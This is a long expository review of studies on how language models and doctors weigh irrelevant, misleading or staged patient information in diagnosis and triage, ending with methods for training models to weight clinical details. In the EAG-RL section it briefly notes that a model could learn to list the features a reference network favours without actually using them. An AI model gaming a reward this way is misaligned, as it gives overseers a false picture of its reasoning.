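Vishwanath and colleagues write that models lack doctors' ability to filter out irrelevant information, but they didn't test any doctors. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024) compare ChatGPT with doctors, though with different distractors. They gave ChatGPT the cases from five earlier experiments in which misleading information had led 265 junior doctors to make more mistakes. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses without and with that information.

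| Misleading information | Junior doctors | ChatGPT 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting findings at the start of the case | 54% → 39% | 58% → 25% |
| Distracting findings at the end | 54% → 44% | 58% → 34% |
| Disruptive patient, first experiment | 64% → 54% | 67% → 50% |
| Disruptive patient, second experiment | 51% → 41% | 63% → 50% |
| Similar cases seen beforehand | 55% → 39% | 75% → 75% |
| Wikipedia page on a similar disease read beforehand | 70% → 56% | 50% → 50% |

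When the misleading information was part of the case, the doctors' scores fell by 12 points on average and ChatGPT's fell by 21, but the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's results for disruptive patients are consistent with a drop from four to three correct answers out of six, and from five to four out of eight, so each drop may come from a single case.

Some of the distracting findings were real evidence. In one case, a man with stomach cancer smoked, had long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers and had a father with a stomach ulcer. All three facts make an ulcer more likely, so a doctor had reason to lean towards that diagnosis, even though it was wrong. A patient's aggression or distrust is closer to a true distractor, and it also made the doctors and ChatGPT less accurate.

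Only the doctors were influenced by what they had seen before the case. A model may have an advantage here, as long as its prompt doesn't include an earlier patient's details.

Other experiments with people had similar results. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students cases with and without distracting findings, and attributed the students' mistakes to premature closure. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which 25 physicians watched recorded consultations. The physicians were more likely to miss key data when two complications occurred together, such as when a patient spoke little English and was also emotionally volatile.

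Irrelevant but striking details can also affect what doctors remember. In *How Malpractice and Error Cases Influence Information Recall in General Practice Residents*, van Sassen, van den Broek and colleagues (2025) had 89 trainee family doctors work through four cases. One group read neutral versions, another read versions with a diagnostic error, and a third also read about the resulting malpractice claim. An hour later, the trainees wrote down everything they remembered.

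The neutral group recalled 19.4% of the facts about the patients, and the malpractice group 12.2%. Van Sassen and colleagues describe this as about a third less clinical information, but the malpractice versions contained more facts, 280 compared with 230. The neutral group therefore recalled about 45 facts and the malpractice group about 34, which is a quarter fewer. The malpractice group also remembered about four details of the claims, which seem to have displaced a larger number of clinical facts.

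This doesn't show that the claims led to wrong diagnoses. The trainees read about the claims only at the end of each case, and the same researchers' earlier experiments found no loss of accuracy on later cases. A doctor can also use a detail and then forget it, as the research on experts' memory showed.

### Unrelated earlier records

Real patient records contain old reports about other problems. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reports affect how models read a chest X-ray. The models received 1,000 X-rays, each with its written report, and had to say whether each X-ray was abnormal. The researchers then added as many as five invented reports, dated to earlier months, including reports on a brain scan, a wrist ultrasound and a knee X-ray.

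With five earlier reports, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Other models' accuracy fell more. LLaVA 1.5, an open general model, fell from 0.79 to 0.66. A small version of MedGemma fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, but its successor, MedGemma 1.5, fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

One of the five reports described an earlier chest X-ray, which is relevant. If the breathless woman's lungs were clear six months ago, any fluid in them now is new. The researchers also had GPT-5 write all the earlier reports to contradict the right answer. If the current X-ray was abnormal, every earlier report was normal, and vice versa. Real old records would sometimes support the right answer, so they would probably lower average accuracy less.

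The added text could still change many individual answers without changing accuracy much. If it turned 60 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy on the 1,000 X-rays would fall by just one point. The negative flip rate measures the harmful changes as the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. It works like the spurious rate in *MedPAIR*, except that the researchers add text instead of removing it.

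Restrepo and colleagues measured how often models' correct answers became wrong (the negative flip rate). The rate was at most 2.8% for GPT-5 and 1.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, but it reached 21.1% for Janus-Pro, a weaker open model.

The published rates seem too low, however. In another part of the study, the researchers replaced the current report with one from a patient whose X-ray showed the opposite. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so at least 66 of every 83 correct answers became wrong. That is 80%, but the published rate is 66%, which comes from dividing by all the answers instead of only the correct ones. If the same mistake affects the figures for earlier reports, Janus-Pro's rate would be about 30%, and GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's would still be under 4%.

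The stronger models could mostly disregard an old report about a knee, but in the replacement test they could not disregard a false report about the X-ray they were given. The false reports lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.18, and instructing models to give the image priority made no meaningful difference.

Repeated information can change answers too. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 1,050 cases, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could name a diagnosis or wait. At some points, the researchers inserted either a finding the model had already seen or irrelevant text. Neither added new information, so the model's next response should have been the same, but it differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. Mentioning the woman's swollen legs again may therefore affect a model's decision even if the model has already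 taken them into account.

### Cases in patients' own words

A patient's way of speaking can make the same facts harder for a model to use. *Same Illness, Different Voice* tests this with 1,000 MedQA cases. A Gemini model retold each case in three ways. One version uses a clinician's language. In another, the patient describes the illness along with worries about money and work. In the third, the patient brings in family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Three physicians checked the versions of 100 cases and found no missing or altered facts.

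Twelve open models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical version, 54.6% on the money and work version and 53.1% on the family and tradition version. In the clinical version of one case, the patient has no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In another version, the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. They apparently took this pertinent negative as a report of hallucinations.

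The wording may not be the whole cause. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, usually added some medical detail, and gave the patient's age as a number only half the time. But missing facts can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical language on 84 patients' versions that included the entire original case.

The researchers tried several remedies with the 11 models that could follow the instructions.

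| Method | Clinical language | Patients' language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Ignore how the patient speaks | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
| Ignore it and reason step by step | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Extract the facts into a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |

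Extraction and rewriting both halved the gap, but extraction did so by making the models worse at everything. The extraction form kept only about 72% of the facts in the patients' versions, while the rewrites kept more than 80%. The form had no field for exposures, so it could easily have left out a patient's career working around asbestos in a shipyard. Part of the benefit of rewriting came from giving the model the exam's original question instead of the patient's version.

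Rewriting also introduces errors. In 34% of the rewrites of patients' versions, the model gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated. Between 19% and 29% contained an invented vital sign, test value or dose. Models also added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies". If the breathless woman hadn't mentioned her penicillin allergy, a rewrite could say she had no allergies even though nobody had asked her. Anyone using this method would need to keep the patient's own account alongside the rewrite.

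*MedDialBench* (2026), which tests models in conversations with simulated patients, found that difficulty expressing symptoms did not by itself reduce accuracy, as long as the patient gave the same amount of information. When patients invented symptoms, the accuracy of five models fell by between 18.8 and 30.6 points. This suggests that false information does more harm than awkward wording. The 12 models in *Same Illness, Different Voice* were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and could not ask the patient questions, which may explain why wording affected them more.

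### Tone and gender in triage

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five models to triage patients by deciding whether they could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. They then changed or removed the patient's gender, or rewrote the description in a more colourful or more uncertain tone. They left out cases in which gender mattered medically.

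On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual physicians did. A colourful tone lowered its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Tone had a larger effect than gender on GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B. MedGemma was the least accurate on the original descriptions but never lost more than 3.6 points, so a model's initial accuracy was a poor predictor of how much rewording would lower it. Models were also more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and rewording often increased this tendency.

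Rewriting the tone may have changed the medical meaning in some cases, so the researchers checked by looking only at cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. On average across the four kinds of change, GPT-4o then lost 3.6 points, Qwen lost 13.0, and the physicians gained 0.8. The models' losses are informative, but the physicians' stability is partly a result of excluding the cases where their majority decision changed.

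*Same Illness, Different Voice* cites a 2025 study, also led by Gourabathina, in which typing errors and informal language changed models' recommendations.

### How much newer models have improved

The newer proprietary models are better at ignoring some kinds of irrelevant text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only one or two points when given five contradictory old reports. Reasoning before answering also seems to help. With Hong and colleagues' harsh distractors, Qwen3-8B lost 29.7 points when it answered immediately and 20.5 when it reasoned first. But these studies used different distractors and tasks, and none of them tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they can't show how much of the problem remains.

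A consumer product from early 2026 still had some of the same weaknesses. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health service, which then used a small version of GPT-5. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered false reassurance or alarm.

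The friend's or relative's opinion had no significant effect when only one level of urgency was right. In borderline cases, where two levels were reasonable, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 32 changed recommendations, 30 were still medically acceptable. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out an important one. For example, the difference between Black and white patients in how often the advice was not urgent enough could have been from about −8 to +14 percentage points.

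Normal test results had a larger effect, helpful in one case and worrying in another. When a 24-year-old had a sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended unnecessary care in 81% of its responses based on symptoms alone, and in none when normal test results were included. When a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts, a message offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses without test results and in none of the 16 with normal ones. Normal blood tests are good evidence against a bacterial throat infection, but they don't show that a suicidal patient is safe. In five further scenarios about suicidal thoughts, the message was often missing even without test results, so normal results were not the only reason it failed to appear.

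## How models revise a judgement and decide what to ask

Most of the experiments so far gave the model a whole case at once. A doctor gets the case in pieces, and after each piece has to decide how much to change the diagnosis and what to find out next. With the breathless 68-year-old woman, the doctor might learn about her earlier heart failure when she arrives, take her temperature a minute later and wait an hour for the BNP result. Researchers have tested language models on both skills, and their results seem to conflict. The models did poorly in several studies, but a model did better than doctors in a study published in Science in April 2026.

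### Script concordance testing

Medical schools use the script concordance test, named after the illness script, to assess the skill of revising a diagnosis. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to build one. Each question gives a short, uncertain case, a diagnosis or plan the doctor is considering, and one new fact. The examinee rates how the fact affects the diagnosis or plan on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly for), where 0 means it makes no difference.

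The test has no answer key in the usual sense. Instead, 10 to 20 experienced doctors answer the questions separately, and each answer earns credit according to how many of them chose it:

credit = panel members who chose the answer ÷ panel members who chose the most popular answer

Suppose a question says that the doctor is considering heart failure in the breathless woman and then hears no third heart sound. An invented panel of 15 might answer like this:

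| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 0.11 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An examinee's score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage. Even an expert would rarely get 100%. Another doctor whose opinions followed the same pattern as this panel's would score 79% on average, while someone guessing at random would score 33%. So a score of 68% doesn't mean what it would in an ordinary exam, and can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of doctors who took the same test.

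Writers of ordinary exams throw out questions on which experts disagree, but script concordance tests include some of them because moderate disagreement helps to separate experienced examinees from inexperienced ones. Fournier and colleagues also warn that an answer of 0 means that a fact has no significance in a particular case, not "I don't know". Novices find this hard to state, and learning to do so takes experience.

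### How the models did

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues collected 750 of these questions from ten international sets, nine of them previously unreleased. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (NEJM AI, 2025) compares ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished that training). PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, lists five of the models' scores.

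| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The better models matched or beat students on several of the sets, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covers only four models, with GPT-4o first at 63.6%, and does not include the best result.

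The models' worst mistakes involved facts that should have changed nothing. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, an article based on an interview with McCoy, reports that about 30% of the questions contained such a fact and that the models treated it as significant about 90% of the time. These mistakes affected about 27% of all the questions, so they could have lowered a model's score by up to 27 points. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because a model that answers +1 still gets partial credit if some of the panel did too.

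McCoy and colleagues also found that the models favoured the ends of the scale, especially models trained to reason step by step before answering. PcMED Project suggests that this training may make a model less flexible when a case is uncertain. That can't be the whole explanation, because o3, a reasoning model, came first, and GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, came second.

The form of the question may contribute. Models sometimes treated an absurd remark in an exam question as a hint. Here the question is about the new fact, so a model may be even more likely to treat it as relevant.

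All the models in the table are more than a year old. ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a public ranking of medical models, lists script concordance as "coming soon", so it does not yet have scores on that test for newer models.

### When the panel is wrong

A high score shows that a model agrees with experienced doctors, but those doctors can all make the same mistake. The Tehran heart specialists, for example, ranked earlier heart failure far too low. Most members of a similar panel might choose 0 for the woman's earlier heart failure. A model that correctly chose +1, because the finding has a likelihood ratio of at least 2.7, would then lose credit.

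The absence of a third heart sound barely lowers the probability of heart failure, so −1 has the right direction and 0 is right for practical purposes. The scale doesn't specify how large a change has to be to count. Some of the models' errors on "neutral" facts may therefore be disagreements about that threshold, although answers of −2 or +2 would still be wrong.

The labels on the scale can also be ambiguous. For questions about diagnosis, Fournier and colleagues suggest "very unlikely" for −2 and "more likely" for +1. "Very unlikely" describes how probable the diagnosis is after the new fact, while "more likely" describes how the probability has changed. If a patient had a 3% chance of a blood clot before an irrelevant fact, a clot would still be "very unlikely" afterwards, and a literal reader could choose −2 instead of 0. A model that read such labels literally would lose marks on any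 of the ten question sets that used them.

A panel of experts is still a reasonable substitute when nobody has measured a finding's likelihood ratio, and a model can learn to imitate the panel. Hudon et al. (2025) report that trained models could reliably simulate experts' answers in script concordance tests. This would make the tests cheaper to produce.

### The pull of an earlier opinion

A model that follows a patient over several hours may read its own earlier estimates along with the new results. Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested how this affects the model's later estimates in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence*. They used the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. Up to four times in the first 24 hours, a model estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within the next day.

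The researchers isolated the effect of the earlier estimate by keeping the patient's measurements the same and changing only the number that the model had supposedly given before. Changing that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. The effect was 24 points in a second group of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs that raise blood pressure.

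The model's summary of the last 24 hours already included most of the measurements behind its earlier estimate, so the estimate was largely redundant. Under Bayes' theorem, a different starting probability should lead to a different result, but a model that adjusted towards this estimate was counting the same evidence twice.

When the model was given its real earlier estimates, its new ones moved further from the actual outcome in 46% of cases and closer to it in 30%. Seven other open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, showed the same tendency. It is unclear how much harm this would do in practice, because the main model, the small Qwen3-8B, could hardly predict who would need a ventilator. It scored 0.545 without its earlier estimates and 0.541 with them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

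Qwen3-8B responded sensibly to new evidence in some ways. When the researchers made a patient's breathing measurements worse, its estimate nearly always rose, and it rose more for larger changes. Much worse measurements raised it by 45 points, while matching improvements lowered it by only 26. Part of this gap arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but a difference remained after adjustment for this. The remaining difference isn't necessarily an error, since a fall in oxygen and an equal rise may not be equally strong evidence.

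In the intensive care test, neutral evidence never changed the model's estimates, and repeated evidence left them unchanged 97% of the time. In script concordance tests, by contrast, the error rate on neutral facts was 90%. The intensive care test consisted mostly of measurements, and nobody asked the model how each one affected a particular diagnosis.

Telling the model that its earlier estimate might be wrong or out of date made its errors slightly larger. Zeng and Zhang then tried a filter that ignored the earlier estimate unless the patient's breathing measurements had changed in the same direction as the model's revision. With a fairly strict version, fewer than half of the revisions that affected accuracy were harmful, down from 60%. But the filter used the earlier estimate in only 5.6% of cases, and the results were no more accurate on average than if the model had never seen that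 estimate.

Another person's opinion can have a similar effect. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, with or without a doctor's list of possible diagnoses. They tested eight models in 21 versions, which mostly differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. The share of models' own lists that included the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points when the doctor's list included it, and fell by 5.4 points when the doctor's list left it out.

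The gain doesn't show that the models reasoned better, because they could have copied the right diagnosis from the doctor. The losses varied widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with more reasoning.

The misleading doctors also suggested harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that clinicians had judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, models repeated 5% of the potentially fatal steps on average, down from 32%.

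### Asking for one item at a time

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, had models choose which facts to request, whereas someone else chose the facts in the tests described so far. Their test, OncoRounds, has 20 invented cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds. The first round is an outpatient visit, the second is a hospital work-up with scans and biopsies, and the third adds the genetic results and treatment history that determine the exact type of cancer and its treatment. At each turn, the model either requests one item or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

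The best of the 32 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% overall, and the average was 56.3%. Models averaged 67% for the diagnosis, 59% for treatment and 44% for the alternatives. They asked for less and less as the cases went on.

| Average across models | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Overall score | 58% | 55% | 51% |

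Some models made only one or two requests in the last round and never saw the genetic results. A doctor who guessed the type of leukaemia without those results could easily choose the wrong drugs.

Models that obtained more of the available data were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.69, which corresponds to about half of the variation in accuracy between models. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. But a generally stronger model may both ask for more data and use it better. Giving the same models the complete records would help to separate the effect of seeking data from the effect of using it well, but the paper does not describe such a comparison.

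The share of data obtained is also a crude measure of how well a model asks questions, because it counts every item equally. A model that ordered every test would score 100%, even though a good doctor would skip the tests that couldn't change the plan.

The falling scores partly reflect stricter marking. In the first round, naming the right broad disease could earn full credit, but by the third, "acute myeloid leukaemia" without its genetic subtype earned half. The share of completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round, 66% remained so in the third, while 49% of the initially correct ones stayed correct. The first rate is about a third higher than the second, although the paper describes it as nearly twice as high.

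The test used only twenty cases, all difficult and all from one specialty. One haematologist wrote every case, and seven others reviewed three each, so most cases had a single outside reviewer. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini marked the answers by majority vote, although GPT-5 Mini was also one of the 32 models tested. Its marks agreed well with the case writer's, with a weighted kappa of 0.80, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

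### Good reasoning from too little data

In OncoRounds, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the written reasoning of 17 models and judged 91% of it high quality. The abstract describes these grades as "decorrelated" from accuracy, but the results show a positive correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.02), so models with better grades tended to be more accurate.

With only 17 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. For the share of data obtained, measured across all 32 models, the range is about 0.45 to 0.84. The ranges overlap so much that the study can't show which better predicts accuracy. It does show that high grades for reasoning were common among models that were often wrong. A model that never asks for the genetic results can still write a sensible argument from the other information.

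Braitsch and colleagues compare the models with inexperienced doctors, who also stop looking too soon. But they didn't give the test to any doctors, and another experiment suggests that doctors might not have requested more than the models did. Ferber and colleagues (2026) built a simulated emergency department from real hospital records and had ten doctors and an AI system, which used GPT-4o and o1-preview, work through the same 311 cases. The AI requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, and the doctors requested 38.3%. The AI was right in 87.8% of cases and the doctors in 78.1%. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, includes these results in a table of studies comparing doctors with AI.

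The doctors may have skipped some procedures because they were already sure of the diagnosis. They were also using an unfamiliar system, and the patients' replies came from text based on discharge summaries. Still, we can't tell whether 57% in OncoRounds is a failure without knowing what a haematologist would have requested.

Models can also do well when they question patients directly. The same table includes a study by Tu and colleagues (2025), in which a specially trained Google model and 20 primary care doctors interviewed actors playing patients by text chat in 159 scenarios. The model put the right diagnosis first 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the doctors, although the doctors weren't used to consulting by text.

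### Cases that arrive in stages

Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues (2026) used a simpler setup where the models received each case in stages but didn't have to ask for anything. Their study in JAMA Network Open tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and collected 16,254 responses, HealthDay (2026) reports. Each model answered 258 questions three times.

With complete information, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to Medical Economics. Mass General Brigham, the study's institution, emphasises this weakness in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*.

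The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is, because it gives no credit for partly correct answers. Peter Attia MD, a medical website, reports that the models' accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Suppose a question lists ten diseases and the model has to decide which of them belong on the differential. If it has an independent 85% chance of getting each decision right, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time, which gives a failure rate of about 80%.

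The study's main score, PrIME-LLM, also looks lower than the accuracy behind it. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy in five areas of clinical reasoning on five spokes of a wheel, joined the points and measured the area inside. As a share of the largest possible area, this is:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

Here a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in the order of the spokes. A model that was right 85% of the time in every area would score 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. The published scores of 64% to 78% correspond to accuracies of about 80% to 88% if accuracy is equal across areas. A weak area lowers this score more than it would lower an ordinary average, which makes sense if a doctor depends on every step. But the score also depends on which areas are next to each other on the wheel.

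### The study in which a model did better than doctors

The *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 in six experiments. One used 143 of the New England Journal's hardest cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). On questions about managing patients, o1 scored 89% and doctors 34%. On a test of diagnostic reasoning, it scored 97% and doctors 74%.

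The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients. From the information available at triage, when the patients had just arrived, o1 named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 of them (67.1%). Two attending physicians did so for 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50%).

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, criticises the study because only the emergency experiment compared the model and doctors directly. In the other five, the doctors' scores came from earlier publications, which used different cases and graders. The 55-point gap on patient management could therefore partly reflect easier cases or more generous marking.

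The same critique argues that the scoring favours long lists. If a marking scheme gives a point for each sensible action and takes none away for unnecessary ones, a model that lists as many actions as it can will outscore a doctor who lists only the three she would take. OncoRounds limits this advantage by counting only a fixed number of the best answers and subtracting points when a list is very long.

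These objections apply less to the emergency experiment, where the model and the doctors read the same records. But the model's lead was not statistically significant at admission, when the records were fuller. With 76 patients, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, so this doesn't show that the doctors had caught up.

### Why the results differ

In the staged-case study, models were weakest at the start of a case, when they had little information. In the emergency experiment, o1 had its clearest lead over doctors at the start. Much of this conflict comes from differences in the tasks the studies set and in whom they compared the models with.

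| Study | How the model gets information | What earns credit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script concordance | One new fact per question | Rating the fact as the panel did | Students, residents and attending physicians |
| OncoRounds | Requests each item | Diagnosis, alternatives and treatment | Reference answers |
| Staged cases | Receives the case in stages | Answers in five areas of reasoning | Reference answers |
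| Science, emergency records | Reads the record so far | Naming the exact diagnosis or a close one | Two doctors with the same records |

Suppose the breathless woman has heart failure, and a model lists heart failure, pneumonia and a blood clot. In the emergency experiment, the model would get credit for naming heart failure. Under the strict rule in the staged-case study, the same list would count as a failure if the reference answer also included a flare-up of chronic lung disease. A doctor's list might fail too, but no doctors took that test.

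It also matters whether a model is given its information or has to ask for it. In the emergency experiment, nurses and doctors had already decided what to ask the patient and what to write down, so o1 only had to interpret what they recorded. If nobody had asked the woman about earlier blood clots, that history would have been missing from the record that o1 and the two doctors read. In OncoRounds, the model has to decide what to ask for, and even the genetic results that would settle the treatment stay hidden until it requests them.

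## Methods for training models to weight patient information

To teach a model how much each patient detail matters, researchers need examples or scores that show this. Doctors can label the details, but this takes a lot of their time, so most training methods use other sources, such as another neural network, clinical guidelines or the answers to exam questions.

### What a relevance label should record

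The label "penicillin allergy: irrelevant" doesn't record which question the doctor was answering. A more useful label would include that question, what the doctor already knew, what role the detail played and how much other doctors agreed. For the breathless 68-year-old woman, the labels might look like this, with invented votes from 15 doctors on how much each detail matters.

| Detail | Decision | Already known | Role | A lot / a little / not at all |
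|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier heart failure | What is wrong? | Age and complaint | Supports heart failure | 11 / 4 / 0 |
| No third heart sound | What is wrong? | Her history | Counts slightly against heart failure | 1 / 5 / 9 |
| Swollen legs | What is wrong? | Full neck veins | Supports heart failure, but mostly redundant | 2 / 6 / 7 |
| Penicillin allergy | What is wrong? | Her history | None | 0 / 0 / 15 |
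| Penicillin allergy | Which antibiotic? | She has pneumonia | Limits treatment | 14 / 1 / 0 |
| Lives alone on a third floor | Can she go home? | Treatment is working | Affects follow-up | 10 / 5 / 0 |

The allergy appears twice because it matters for only one of the two decisions. Swollen legs would need a second row if the doctor had examined the patient's legs before her neck, because the swelling would then be new evidence.

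The individual votes are worth keeping because a single combined label hides disagreement. Hao and colleagues combined the trainees' labels in *MedPAIR* by majority vote, so a sentence that two of three trainees considered essential would get the same label as one that all three considered essential. But doctors can also agree on a wrong weight, as the Tehran heart specialists did, so the label should include a measured likelihood ratio if one exists.

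Doctors should label which patient details matter before they learn the diagnosis, since hindsight changes what seems relevant. They should also rate every detail, because experts often don't mention findings they take for granted. Labels from doctors who then get the diagnosis wrong are still worth keeping, because discarding them, as *MedPAIR* did, removes the hardest cases and makes doctors appear to agree more than they do.

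Such labels take a lot of doctors' time. If fifteen doctors each rated 20 details for three decisions, they would make 900 judgements about a single patient. At about nine seconds per judgement, the pace of the *MedPAIR* trainees, that is more than two hours of combined work.

### Learning from another network: EAG-RL

In *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict from electronic health records (EHRs) whether a patient would die in hospital or return within 30 days. Their method is expert-attention guided reinforcement learning (EAG-RL). The "expert" is a small neural network rather than a doctor. The network, ConCare, was trained on patient records, and Fang and colleagues treat the features it weights most heavily as the important ones.

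The training has three steps:

1. The language model searches for good reasoning paths. It breaks the prediction into smaller questions, such as whether the patient has signs of infection, and answers them one by one. It finishes with a probability and a list of important features. A search program has it try several paths for each patient and scores the results.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the highest-scoring paths.
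3. Reinforcement learning then improves the model further by scoring its new answers.

The search and the reinforcement learning use the same kind of score:

score = λ × prediction reward + (1 − λ) × overlap

The prediction reward is higher when the model gave a higher probability to what actually happened. λ sets the balance between the two parts and was 0.6 in the search. The overlap compares the model's list of important features with ConCare's:

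overlap = features on both lists ÷ features on at least one list

Suppose the model lists age, oxygen level and BNP, and ConCare picks oxygen level, BNP, heart rate and kidney function. Two features are on both lists and there are five different features in all, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4.

The overlap doesn't depend on whether a finding was present or absent, or on how the model interpreted it. A model that treated a low oxygen level as a good sign would score as well as one that treated it as a danger. The overlap depends only on what the model writes, so the model could learn to list the features ConCare weights most heavily without using them.

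Fang and colleagues report an average gain of 14.62% over prompting the same models without training. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on predicting deaths among patients at Tongji Hospital in China, and deaths and readmissions in MIMIC-IV, a large set of American hospital records. The gain appears to be relative to the best prompt on each measure, and corresponds to about six points on a scale of 0 to 100.

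The overlap reward seems to account for only a small part of this. The table measures Qwen2.5-7B's success by how often it gives a higher risk of death to a MIMIC-IV patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would score 50%.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Best prompt, no training | 63.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.7% |
| Full EAG-RL | 77.2% |
| EAG-RL without the overlap reward | 75.6% |
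| EAG-RL without the exploration adjustment | 66.2% |

The exploration adjustment allows larger training updates when the model was less certain about the features it listed. Removing this adjustment lowered the score by 11 points, while removing the overlap reward lowered it by 1.6. Only 17 of the 200 test patients died, so a difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance. Removing the overlap reward had a larger effect on another measure for the Tongji patients, lowering the score from 83.0 to 76.6.

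EAG-RL does handle reordered data better than ConCare. When Fang and colleagues shuffled the measurements in each record, ConCare's accuracy dropped sharply, while the language model's held steady. This matters in practice because hospitals store their data in different orders.

### Directing attention to guideline evidence

In *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used clinical guidelines to decide what a model should attend to. Their method, etiology-aware attention supervision, covers appendicitis, pancreatitis and cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), three abdominal emergencies that doctors can confuse.

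The researchers first drew up a schema of the diagnostic evidence in guidelines for the three diseases. A language model marked this evidence in patients' records, and people corrected the marks. To choose attention heads, the components that set a model's attention weights, the researchers counted how often each head gave the most weight to a word inside marked evidence. They chose four high-scoring heads in each model.

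Fine-tuning works by reducing a loss, a number that measures the model's error. Li and colleagues added a second term to it:

loss = diagnosis error + w × (1 − average share of attention on marked evidence)

If the chosen heads give 30% of their attention to the marked evidence, the second term is 0.7w; at 60%, it is 0.4w. The weight w shrinks to zero by the end of training, so this term has the most influence early on.

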